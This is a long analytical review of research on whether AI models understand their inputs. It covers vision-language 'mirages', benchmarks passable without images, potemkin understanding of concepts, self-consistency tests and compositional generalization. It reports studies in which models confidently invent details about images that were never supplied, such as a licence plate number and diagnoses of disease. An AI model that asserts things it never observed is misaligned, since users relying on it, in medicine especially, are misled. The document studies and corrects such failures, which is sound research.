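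Readers could easily draw three different conclusions from this: that models can pass a visual benchmark without seeing the images, that they ignore the images they do get, or that they can't tell when an image is missing. One of these can be true without the others. A student who could guess most of an anatomy exam from the wording may still look at the diagrams, and would certainly notice if they were missing.

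### Descriptions of nothing

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images that don't exist, with ten questions in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds, circuits and handwriting. They sent the questions as plain text, and GPT-5 checked whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They call it a mirage when a response does neither.

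The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompt included a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas license plate reading "BYR 3342" and a crowd of ninety-eight people. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

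Across 200 runs for each of five kinds of medical image, Gemini 3 Pro's descriptions of nonexistent images contained more diagnoses of disease, such as melanoma and heart attack, than normal findings. But the prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, so the model was also accepting the user's claim. The same statement made mirages more common in the companies' chat apps, which otherwise detected missing images more often than the versions programmers use.

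The interpretable-input explanation predicts roughly this, because a question about "this X-ray" presupposes an X-ray, just as Sejnowski's question presupposed that people walk across the Channel.

### What the mirage score overstates

To see how much benchmarks depend on images, Asadi and colleagues defined a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the image}}{\text{accuracy with the image}}$$

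They calculated it for Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were near the top of that range.

The mirage score counts correct guesses as performance that doesn't depend on the image. If a model gets 45% of four-option questions right without the image and 60% with it, its mirage score is 45/60, or 0.75. Random guessing would get 25% right in both conditions, and subtracting that from both accuracies lowers the ratio to 20/35, or 0.57. A model that learned nothing from either the text or the image would score 25% both times, for a mirage score of 1.

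The same correction changes the published results. The table uses GPT-5.1's scores on tests of microscopy, medicine and university subjects, with five options per question on the first two tests and four on the last.

| Benchmark | Without image | With image | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
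| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Chance also weakens another of the study's main results, that accuracy without images always exceeded the extra accuracy gained from them. VQA-RAD, one of the six benchmarks, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. Random guessing gets half of these right, so even a model that read every scan perfectly could gain only another 50 points from the images.

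Even the corrected score doesn't measure how often a model ignored the image. In the example, the model could have answered many of the questions with or without using the image, and the score can't show whether it used the image when it had one.

### Passing a benchmark blind

The claim that models can pass some benchmarks without seeing the images still holds after the correction. The clearest case is Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat all the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

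The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds, because the human scores in *ReXVQA* (2025) come from three radiology residents who read 200 cases, and the best of them got 77% right. The small model was also trained on 100,000 questions in the same style, so it could learn which wrong options the question writers tended to use. Its score shows that many answers can be guessed from the test's wording, but not that other models get their answers that way.

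Benchmark designers often look for such giveaways by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1, and its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they left the image out without saying so. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, better with it in five and equally well in two. They suggest that a model that proceeds as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That may be right, but the instruction also asked for a reason for each answer and may have made the model more cautious. In either case, this screening method probably misses some questions that models can answer without the image.

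Their proposed repair, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image, then compares the models on the rest. With three models, this removed 74% to 77% of the questions in each benchmark and changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks.

Much of that removal would happen by luck. If three models guess at random on questions with four options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.75^3$, or 58%, of the questions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same rule to five other models and ten datasets. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, where independent guessing would have flagged 70%, and only 17.5% of the open-ended questions, which are almost impossible to guess correctly.

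How much an image helps depends heavily on the benchmark. In the same study, images raised average accuracy from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents, but only from 41% to 43% on MedXpertQA-MM. A tight limit on response length may have lowered some scores, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Whether models use the images they get

B-Clean also produced good evidence that models use images. It left 428 questions from MMMU-Pro that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had all failed to answer correctly without the images. With the images, the three models got 67% to 73% right, where guessing would get about 25%. On the questions left from MicroVQA, they got only 15% to 23% right, about what guessing among five options would give.

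*Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested models on 300 new drawings of 25 classical illusions, which no model could have memorised. The drawings included control versions without the elements that mislead people. In some of these controls, one line was 10% longer than the other, or one disc 10% larger. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the larger side in 77% of calls without extended thinking and 100% with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 99% and 100%. The models could not have reached these scores without looking at the drawings, because they had to choose between the two sides and "same", and guessing would be right only a third of the time.

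But the models didn't always rely on the details of the image. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs seem to mark the corners of a triangle, so people see one that isn't there. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle, but in 90% to 100% of calls the models still reported a triangle. They made the same kind of error on four other figures. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its usual answer before the models answered. The models seem to have recognized the famous figure and answered from memory.

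An object's surroundings can mislead a model in a similar way. A baseball field, for example, can lead it to report a glove that isn't in the picture. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven open models whether photographs contained particular objects. With no image, accuracy dropped to near chance. When the researchers edited a photograph to replace the object with an unrelated one, six of the models still said the original object was there in 27% to 63% of cases.

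Causal interventions support the view that images influence answers. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count coloured objects in computer-drawn scenes while writing out its reasoning. Blocking access to the image partway through lowered accuracy. Replacing the model's stored information about the image with information from another scene moved its answers towards that scene's count. Both changes had less effect once the model had written down the colours it needed.

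When the text and the image point to different answers, models often follow the text. Researchers call this language bias and have known about it in visual question answering for about a decade. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach" next to a photograph in which the women play soccer and some men play volleyball. A model may fill in "volleyball" because that is what people usually play on beaches.

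Fang and colleagues collected cases in which four models guessed wrongly from the text alone and kept that answer after getting the image. The models still correctly answered 64% to 93% of questions such as whether anyone in the picture was playing soccer, but only 16% to 30% of questions such as whether the women were playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right evidence but that the wording can then override it. However, the correct answer was always yes for the first kind of question and always no for the second, so a habit of saying yes would produce much the same pattern. That habit can't be the whole explanation, because the models did better on both kinds of question in cases where the image had corrected their guess.

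### Looking for mirages inside the network

A model's correct answer to a question with an image attached doesn't show whether the image mattered. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to determine this from the model's internal representations. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and as not mirage-like if the model said it couldn't answer without the image. They excluded unclear cases.

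A probe trained on such labels might learn only which topics produce mirages. To prevent this, Ben-Levi and colleagues reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings that got opposite labels with the same image. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, a simple probe of the main internal state was right 72% of the time for Ovis2.5-2B and 61% for Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the response reached 65% and 52%. The probe therefore detected some information beyond the wording, but it was only seven to nine percentage points more accurate.

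Another probe used the difference between a model's internal states with and without the image, and reached 92% for Ovis and 77% for Qwen. The labels also came from comparing the two runs, which makes these scores less informative. The probe may partly have detected that the model had refused in the run without the image.

The main weakness is the "mirage-like" label. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a ripe banana and asks what colour the banana is. The model will probably say "yellow" with or without the photograph, so the response counts as mirage-like even if the model used the photograph. The label identifies questions that a model can answer without the image, but it doesn't establish that the model ignored the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe the label as a proxy and their results as correlational.

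They also propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text. In the other, it forms a false picture internally and answers from that. As evidence, they compare the probability of the correct answer $a^*$ given the question $Q$ with its probability after an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?":

$$\text{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid \text{empty prompt})$$

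For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD, the average was −0.41, so the question typically made the right answer less likely, yet mirages were common there too. Ben-Levi and colleagues infer that false internal pictures are responsible. But nobody has found such a picture, and a model could also get many yes/no questions right by default.

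Ahmed and colleagues tested the probes as a practical detector on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using blank and mismatched images. The probes cut the share of mirages from 74% to 13%, but accuracy on questions with the right image also fell, from 46% to 39%.

### Whether a model can tell that an image is missing

The blind benchmark runs are weak evidence here, because most of the prompts ordered the model to choose exactly one answer. Phantom-0 is a fairer test, since the models were free to object. But results differ a lot between tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that when OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a chart benchmark, its earlier model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time.

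Asking a model to check whether an image fits the question can make it much better at catching wrong or missing images. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions with the right image, a wrong image or a black rectangle. Under an ordinary prompt, when the image was wrong or black, Claude Opus 4.8 answered without expressing doubt in 76% of cases and GPT-5.4 did so in 97%. When the models were also asked to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted only 15% of the wrong or black images and GPT-5.4 accepted 24%, and both rejected at most 3% of the right ones. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, still accepted 81% of the wrong or black images.

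The ordinary-prompt figures are probably too high, because the judge read only the response and would count an accurate description of the wrong image as a mirage, but the change is far too large for that to explain. The stronger models can usually tell that an image doesn't fit the question, but they don't check unless someone asks. Smaller models may be unable to tell. Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to questions with no image, and six of seven open models essentially never chose it. Two of those six did choose it about 80% of the time when the image was mostly noise.

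Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training, which rewards correct answers about images that are always present. They show that the best model that ignores images has a higher average penalty than the best model overall by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $A$ is the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. $H$ measures the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is the information that the image adds. If the text leaves two equally likely answers and the image settles which is right, ignoring the image costs $\log 2$, or about 0.69 per question. If the text already settles the answer, ignoring the image costs nothing. And because no training example lacks its image, the penalty puts no direct constraint on what the model does when one is missing.

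They therefore trained models to decline when the image was black or didn't match the question. Across ten models, the share of mirages on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the models also declined some questions they could have answered. In four training runs of the same model, this happened with 3.5–25% of the valid images.

The models learned different things from different training examples. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on only valid and black images, it stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 92% of mismatched ones. It had learned to recognise a black rectangle but not to check whether an image could answer the question. When the training also included mismatched images, it produced mirages for 17% of wrong images of the same type, such as another patient's X-ray, and about 1% of images of a different type.

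## Concepts that models define correctly and misapply

A model can fail even when the prompt is clear and complete. Asked what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, GPT-4o correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended in "out", it supplied "soft". Asked whether those two words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

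In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. They call this failure a potemkin, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and argue that no person would give this combination of answers. If models can, exams written for people may not show what models understand.

### Why exams work for people

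An exam can test a person's understanding of a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is again the correct one. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set of strings $S$ such that

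$$\text{if } f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \text{ then } f = f^*.$$

Suppose people only ever interpret "haiku" in one of three ways: lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, lines of 5, 8 and 5, or any three-line poem. If an examiner shows them a 5-8-5 poem and asks whether it is a haiku, only people with the correct 5-7-5 interpretation will say no, so that poem alone is a keystone.

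Suppose a model treats any three-line poem with 17 syllables as a haiku. It correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18 syllables, but it would accept a 6-6-5 poem. The model has passed the keystone with the wrong interpretation, which Mancoridis and colleagues call potemkin understanding. If some people made the same mistake, the 5-8-5 poem would no longer be a keystone, and the examiner would have to add the 6-6-5 poem.

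Exams written for people are valid for models if models misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. If models also misunderstand them in other ways, a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on more questions of the same kind, but it may still misapply the concept in other tasks.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove this problem. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes estimating a model's capabilities from many benchmarks at once, which reduces the effect of errors specific to any one benchmark. But if all the benchmarks assume that models misunderstand concepts the way humans do, the combined estimate will too.

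The formal definition is also very strict. A single wrong label anywhere in $\mathcal{X}$ makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, so a poet who misjudges one borderline haiku would not count as understanding haikus. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the study, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* that "there's definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for something to understand. In practice, the question is how often models fail and whether people would fail as often.

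### Defining concepts and using them

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory and 11 were psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers gave it three kinds of task:

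- Classifying: deciding whether something is an example of the concept.
- Generating: producing an example that meets extra constraints, such as a theme or a required word.
- Editing: changing a text so that it becomes an example or stops being one, such as by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The overall failure rates, called potemkin rates, were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The models classified 27.5% of the examples incorrectly. Someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make guessing equal 1, which gives the 0.55.

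The study doubles only the classification rate, not the rates for generating and editing. A critical post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, mistakenly halves all three and arrives at 20% for generating and editing. The study's figures for Gemini 2.0 confirm that the generating rate is not doubled. The model's failure rate for generating examples from game theory was 1.00 with a standard error of zero, so it failed every time.

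The average share of wrong answers across the seven models varied a lot by domain:

| Domain | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory has both the lowest error rate for classifying and by far the highest for generating. The generating tasks required much more than understanding the concept. One asked for a game with nine possible outcomes, of which an exact number had to be Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Some prompts also required every number in the game to be different. A model that understands Pareto optimality could easily miscount or repeat a number, so the 71% error rate for generating partly measures how well models satisfy several constraints at once.

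Classifying avoids that problem, but in the domain where models did worst, the correct answers are debatable. Models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, which means assuming that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. Such posts can be read in more than one way, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists.

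Game theory examples can usually be classified from the numbers they give. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, misclassified 9% of them, compared with 24% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. Some of the gap between defining a concept and using it may therefore arise because models answer without working through the case.

### Whether people make the same mistakes

The study had no human control group. The critical post's objection is that students can and do memorise definitions without being able to apply them. This objection is central because a definition is a keystone only if everyone who can give it also understands the concept. If people also recite definitions and misapply them, a model that does so may be failing in the same way people do. The post's guess is that people would fail less often than the models did, but nobody measured this.

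Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. In one, GPT-4o correctly states that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gives an impossible length, though any length between 5 and 9 would work.

This is a convincing example of a strange mistake. But the researchers picked the examples, which are little evidence of how often people would misclassify an anacoluthon, a sudden break in a sentence's grammar. For the biases, the psychologists' labels could provide a partial baseline by showing how often one of the three disagreed with the other two.

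The researchers also anticipated the objection that a definition alone is a weak keystone. In a simulation, they required the correct definition plus up to four correct classifications, then checked whether the model got ten more questions about the concept right. The average success rate rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications, a gain they describe as modest.

But getting ten questions right in a row is hard. Someone who answers each question correctly 91% of the time, with independent errors, will get all ten right only about 40% of the time. So even the 0.40 is compatible with quite good use of the concept.

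The 0.19 also suggests that the models' errors clustered, with some concepts used almost perfectly and others badly. If the models had been right 72.5% of the time on every concept, they would have got ten in a row only about 4% of the time. A strict requirement can hide partial success in other tests too. In the grid puzzles of *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one query in 93% of tasks but all ten in only 23%.

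*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared how models and people judge whether someone has broken a rule, and the models responded to a subtle difference between cases as people did. Some models ignored a time limit that the prompt merely described, which made them less like people but not obviously worse at applying the rule. For most models, extra reasoning made no significant difference. This is good evidence that models can apply a concept as people do, although rule-breaking is only one concept and probably familiar from their training data.

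A correct definition may also be weaker evidence than the 94.2% suggests. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models judged definitions that researchers had falsified, often by leaving something out. One definition said that a conversational system's interaction resembles a human dialogue, but omitted the condition that the interaction be between the user and the system. Models accepted some of these definitions, and reasoning could make this worse. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. Sometimes the reasoning supplied the missing condition instead of identifying the omission.

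People might well miss some of these omissions too, since the shortened definitions are still plausible. But a model that accepts an incorrect definition when it can write a correct one has not checked one against the other.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Someone who misapplies a concept may be following a wrong rule consistently or may have no stable rule. To find out which was true of models, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine of them generate five examples and five non-examples of each concept, such as slant rhyme (a near rhyme like "time" and "mine"). In a separate query, they asked the same model whether each of its answers was an example of the concept.

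The incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which a model's answers conflicted, so 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is the level expected from guessing. The average was 0.22, which means answers conflicted in 11% of cases. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini (about 1.5% of cases) to 0.64 for GPT-4o (32%). Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models hold conflicting notions of the same concept.

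That conclusion fits GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases. In game theory, Claude did so slightly more than half the time, no better than guessing. But each of the other seven models contradicted itself less than 10% of the time.

In the self-consistency test, Gemini 2.0 gave inconsistent answers in under 5% of cases, but it misclassified 27% of the examples in the main test. It might have been following stable but wrong rules, like a person who thinks that haikus have a 5-8-5 pattern. Or the main test might have been harder, because the examples in the self-consistency test came from the models themselves and could have been obvious ones.

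### The claimed lower bound

Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the search for potemkins. They started with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. To catch graders that approve everything, the researchers had the model add a subtle error to each answer and grade the altered version.

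The average potemkin rate was 0.62. This is again a doubled figure, meaning that 31% of the grades differed from what the researchers expected.

They argue that this rate is a lower bound. If the model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both are signs of misunderstanding. But the procedure doesn't count wrong answers that the model approves.

The weak point is the grading, as one of the paper's own examples shows. A Claude model had to work out how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers. It answered "third cousins", then rejected that answer when grading it. The answer was correct, because the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins.

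A grader can make a mistake without misunderstanding the concept. Graders were told to approve an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so any small slip was a reason to reject it. They also had to find errors that were deliberately subtle, and a grader that missed one may still have understood the concept. And if the model failed to add a real error when it altered an answer, a grader that correctly approved that answer would be marked wrong.

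Because there were equal numbers of original and altered answers, the doubling also makes 0.62 the sum of the rate at which models rejected their own answers and the rate at which they approved altered ones. If both kinds of failure happened on the same questions, as few as 31% of the questions would have involved any failure. So a reasonable minimum for how often something went wrong in answering, altering or grading is 31%, not 62%. Neither figure is a minimum for how often models misunderstood the concept.

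A better self-consistency score also doesn't reliably come with a lower automated rate. O3-mini had the best self-consistency score (0.03) but an automated rate of 0.66, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest automated rate (0.36) despite a very poor self-consistency score of 0.61. The critical post notes that reasoning models were more coherent without having lower potemkin rates, but has no explanation. The tests may measure different abilities, since one requires a model to recognise its own examples and the other requires it to find errors in longer answers.

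### One set of concepts measured in three ways

An earlier experiment looked for incoherence without relying on right and wrong answers. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, studied how people and models organise 30 concepts: 15 tools and 15 reptiles or amphibians. They used three tasks:

- Listing features, such as having claws, and checking which of the concepts have them.
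- Choosing which of two words is closer in meaning to a third.
- Rating the similarity of every pair of concepts from 1 to 7.

For each task, the concepts were placed in a three-dimensional map, with similar concepts close together. The maps were then aligned to calculate how much of the variation in one map's distances was explained by the other map.

People's maps agreed closely, at 96% between features and word choices, 84% between features and ratings, and 72% between word choices and ratings. The feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, while Americans did the other two tasks in English about two decades later, so the agreement extended across languages and cultures.

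GPT-3's maps agreed less. Its features and word choices reached 72%, but its ratings accounted for less than half the variation in either of the other maps. Comparing GPT-3's maps with people's shows where the problem lay:

| GPT-3's task | People's features | People's word choices | People's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Word choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

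Two of GPT-3's three maps were close to people's, but the one based on ratings was not. Suresh and colleagues suggest that language models may lack a stable conceptual core, because their representation of each word depends on the surrounding text. That is possible, but GPT-3 may instead have been bad at using a seven-point scale, which could have made its ratings erratic even if it organised reptiles and tools in much the same way throughout.

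The human maps also combine answers from many people, which averages out individual mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how coherent one person would be. Having models reason step by step brought their maps closer to people's, but it made only some models' maps more consistent with one another. The experiment covered just 30 concrete objects, and the GPT-3 and FLAN models it tested are now very old.

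### Newer models as generators and evaluators

The models in the potemkin study are also old, from 2024 and early 2025. A later study by one of the same researchers covers newer ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each of 12 tests, a model first generates something with a particular property and then evaluates whether it has that property. The score corrects for chance:

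$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what guessing would give. Models averaged 0.89 when generating an example of a concept and 0.67 when generating a non-example. The average of the two is 0.78, which equals an incoherence score of 0.22 on the earlier scale. The older models had the same average.

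Models may still have improved, because the concepts were different and the new prompts asked for examples outside the standard textbook ones, which makes the task harder. Scores also differed widely between models. GPT-5 scored 0.96 for examples and 0.91 for non-examples, while Mistral Large scored 0.64 and −0.44.

Some other scores were much lower. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options was correct, added "none of the above" and then solved the new question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, meaning it chose "none of the above" only about 30% of the time. We can't tell from the score whether it failed at rewriting the question or at solving it, because if it had accidentally left one of the original options correct, choosing that option would have been right.

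Models scored −0.08 on average when they had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. The task's wording may partly explain this poor result, because it defined reasoning as incomplete if an expert couldn't determine the answer from it. The sample response justified choosing 11 as the prime number by noting that it isn't divisible by 2 or 3, which leaves out a step, but any expert would know the answer anyway.

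More generally, a model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score on ten of the 12 tests. The evaluator's consistent answer in those ten is always "yes", because for non-examples the question is whether the text is an invalid example. The 2025 test was better in this respect, since half of its cases called for a "no". Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

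A test of whether more consistent models are more reliable used mistakes that doctors had confirmed in models' medical answers. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their accuracy on medical exam questions. A model with a consistency score 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

A model can be consistent and still make mistakes, because it can apply a wrong rule consistently. A model that used a 5-8-5 syllable rule for haikus could write them, recognise them and correct other poems to fit the pattern without contradicting itself. But the evidence for a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy is thin. The study compared at most ten models, and within a single model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. The association across models was also much weaker without the test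 of incomplete reasoning, on which models as a group did no better than guessing.

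## New combinations of known words and rules

A model that has a concept should be able to apply it to something it has just learned. A child who knows what "twice" means and learns to skip can skip twice without further lessons. A learner that has only memorised whole phrases would have to be taught "skip twice" separately.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the ability to handle new combinations of known words and rules, and so are not plausible models of the mind. Researchers still disagree about whether they were right.

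### "Jump twice"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, made the question testable with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network reads a command and writes out the actions, so "walk" becomes WALK and "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN. If $m(x)$ is the action sequence for a command $x$, the rule for "twice" is

$$m(x \text{ twice}) = m(x)\,m(x)$$

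Suppose a learner sees "walk", "walk twice" and "jump". The first two suggest that "twice" repeats whatever comes before it, and the third gives $m(\text{jump}) = \text{JUMP}$. Applying the rule to "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP. But a learner could also fit all three examples by storing "walk twice" as a single item, and it would then have no answer for "jump twice".

Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and were standard before the transformers used in current language models. They trained the networks on "jump" by itself and on the other actions in all their combinations, then tested them on every longer command containing "jump". The best network got 1.2% of the test commands right.

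The same kinds of network did well when the researchers split the commands at random. The best network, trained on 80% of the commands, got 99.8% of the rest right. One network trained on only 4% still got about 93% right. So the networks could handle commands they had never seen if the parts had appeared in similar contexts.

When "turn left" replaced "jump" as the held-out command, the best score was 90.3%, probably because the action LTURN also occurred in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP had occurred only in the answer to "jump". Still, one network failed on "jump right and turn left" even though it correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice".

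Lake and Baroni objected to their own test because one example of "jump" on its own gives a network little reason to treat jumping as the same kind of thing as walking, while people already know that it is. So they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38% when they added eight and 88% when they added 32. Because accuracy rose gradually, the network seems more likely to have accumulated patterns than to have discovered a rule.

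Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen created a similar test with English sentences, *COGS* (2020), in which a network translates each sentence into a logical formula. For example, training might include "the cake on the plate" only as the object of a verb, while the test uses it as the subject. Networks did worse on new sentence structures than on new words in familiar structures. But *ReCOGS* (2023) showed that incidental details of how the formulas were written strongly affected scores. A network could therefore fail because of the notation, even if it had combined the meanings correctly.

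### A network trained to recombine

Lake and Baroni (2023) returned to the problem in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a small, mostly standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters, but changed the training. In each training episode, the network received a few examples in a made-up language and had to carry out new instructions in that language. The words had new meanings in the next episode, so memorising what "dax" meant did not help. The network could improve only by getting better at working out meanings from examples and combining them. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

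They tested people and the network on the same language, which was not among the 100,000 training episodes. In one version, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Three other words act on them:

- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" is red, red, red.
- "Blicket" alternates its two neighbours, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

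The answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is then blue, green, red, green. "Wif blicket dax" gives green, red, green, and "kiki" puts the blue circle in front of those three. Participants had to infer all this from 14 examples.

The 25 people gave the right answer 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make human kinds of mistakes at about the human rate, so the close match is less impressive than it looks. The best of ten training runs got everything right when the network always gave its most probable answer, which is better evidence of its ability.

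A version of the same method cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test and from 6.08% to 0.87% on the parts of COGS that test new words. The network got everything wrong on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than any in training, and on the new sentence structures in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new task resembles the training episodes but won't help a network generalize beyond them.

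Critics think even that overstates what the method achieves. Woydt and Wüst (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that such networks succeed, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) adds that the method is extremely sensitive to details of the training data, and that good behaviour doesn't explain why a network behaves systematically or guarantee that it will. The objection about explanation and guarantees matters most to a theory of the mind, but the sensitivity to training data matters more for deciding whether a network has the concept "twice", since the concept shouldn't depend on which symbols or grammar the training used.

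Large language models can also recombine material in a prompt, although nobody trained them on episodes like these. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that predicting text on a large enough scale may be a kind of meta-learning, because some passages introduce an idea and then use it in a new way.

### Which combinations training has to include

According to *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025), larger networks and more data can be enough for compositional generalization, provided the training data include every component and a sufficiently diverse set of combinations. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) describes this condition as common to this line of research. For images too, adding data is not enough unless it also adds variety, according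 to *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), so more photographs of red cars and blue boats would not make up for the absence of blue cars.

Pruthi and colleagues tested the condition by training small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to six-letter strings, then evaluating them on new sequences of the same functions. Some networks learned to give only the final result, while others learned to write out the result of each step.

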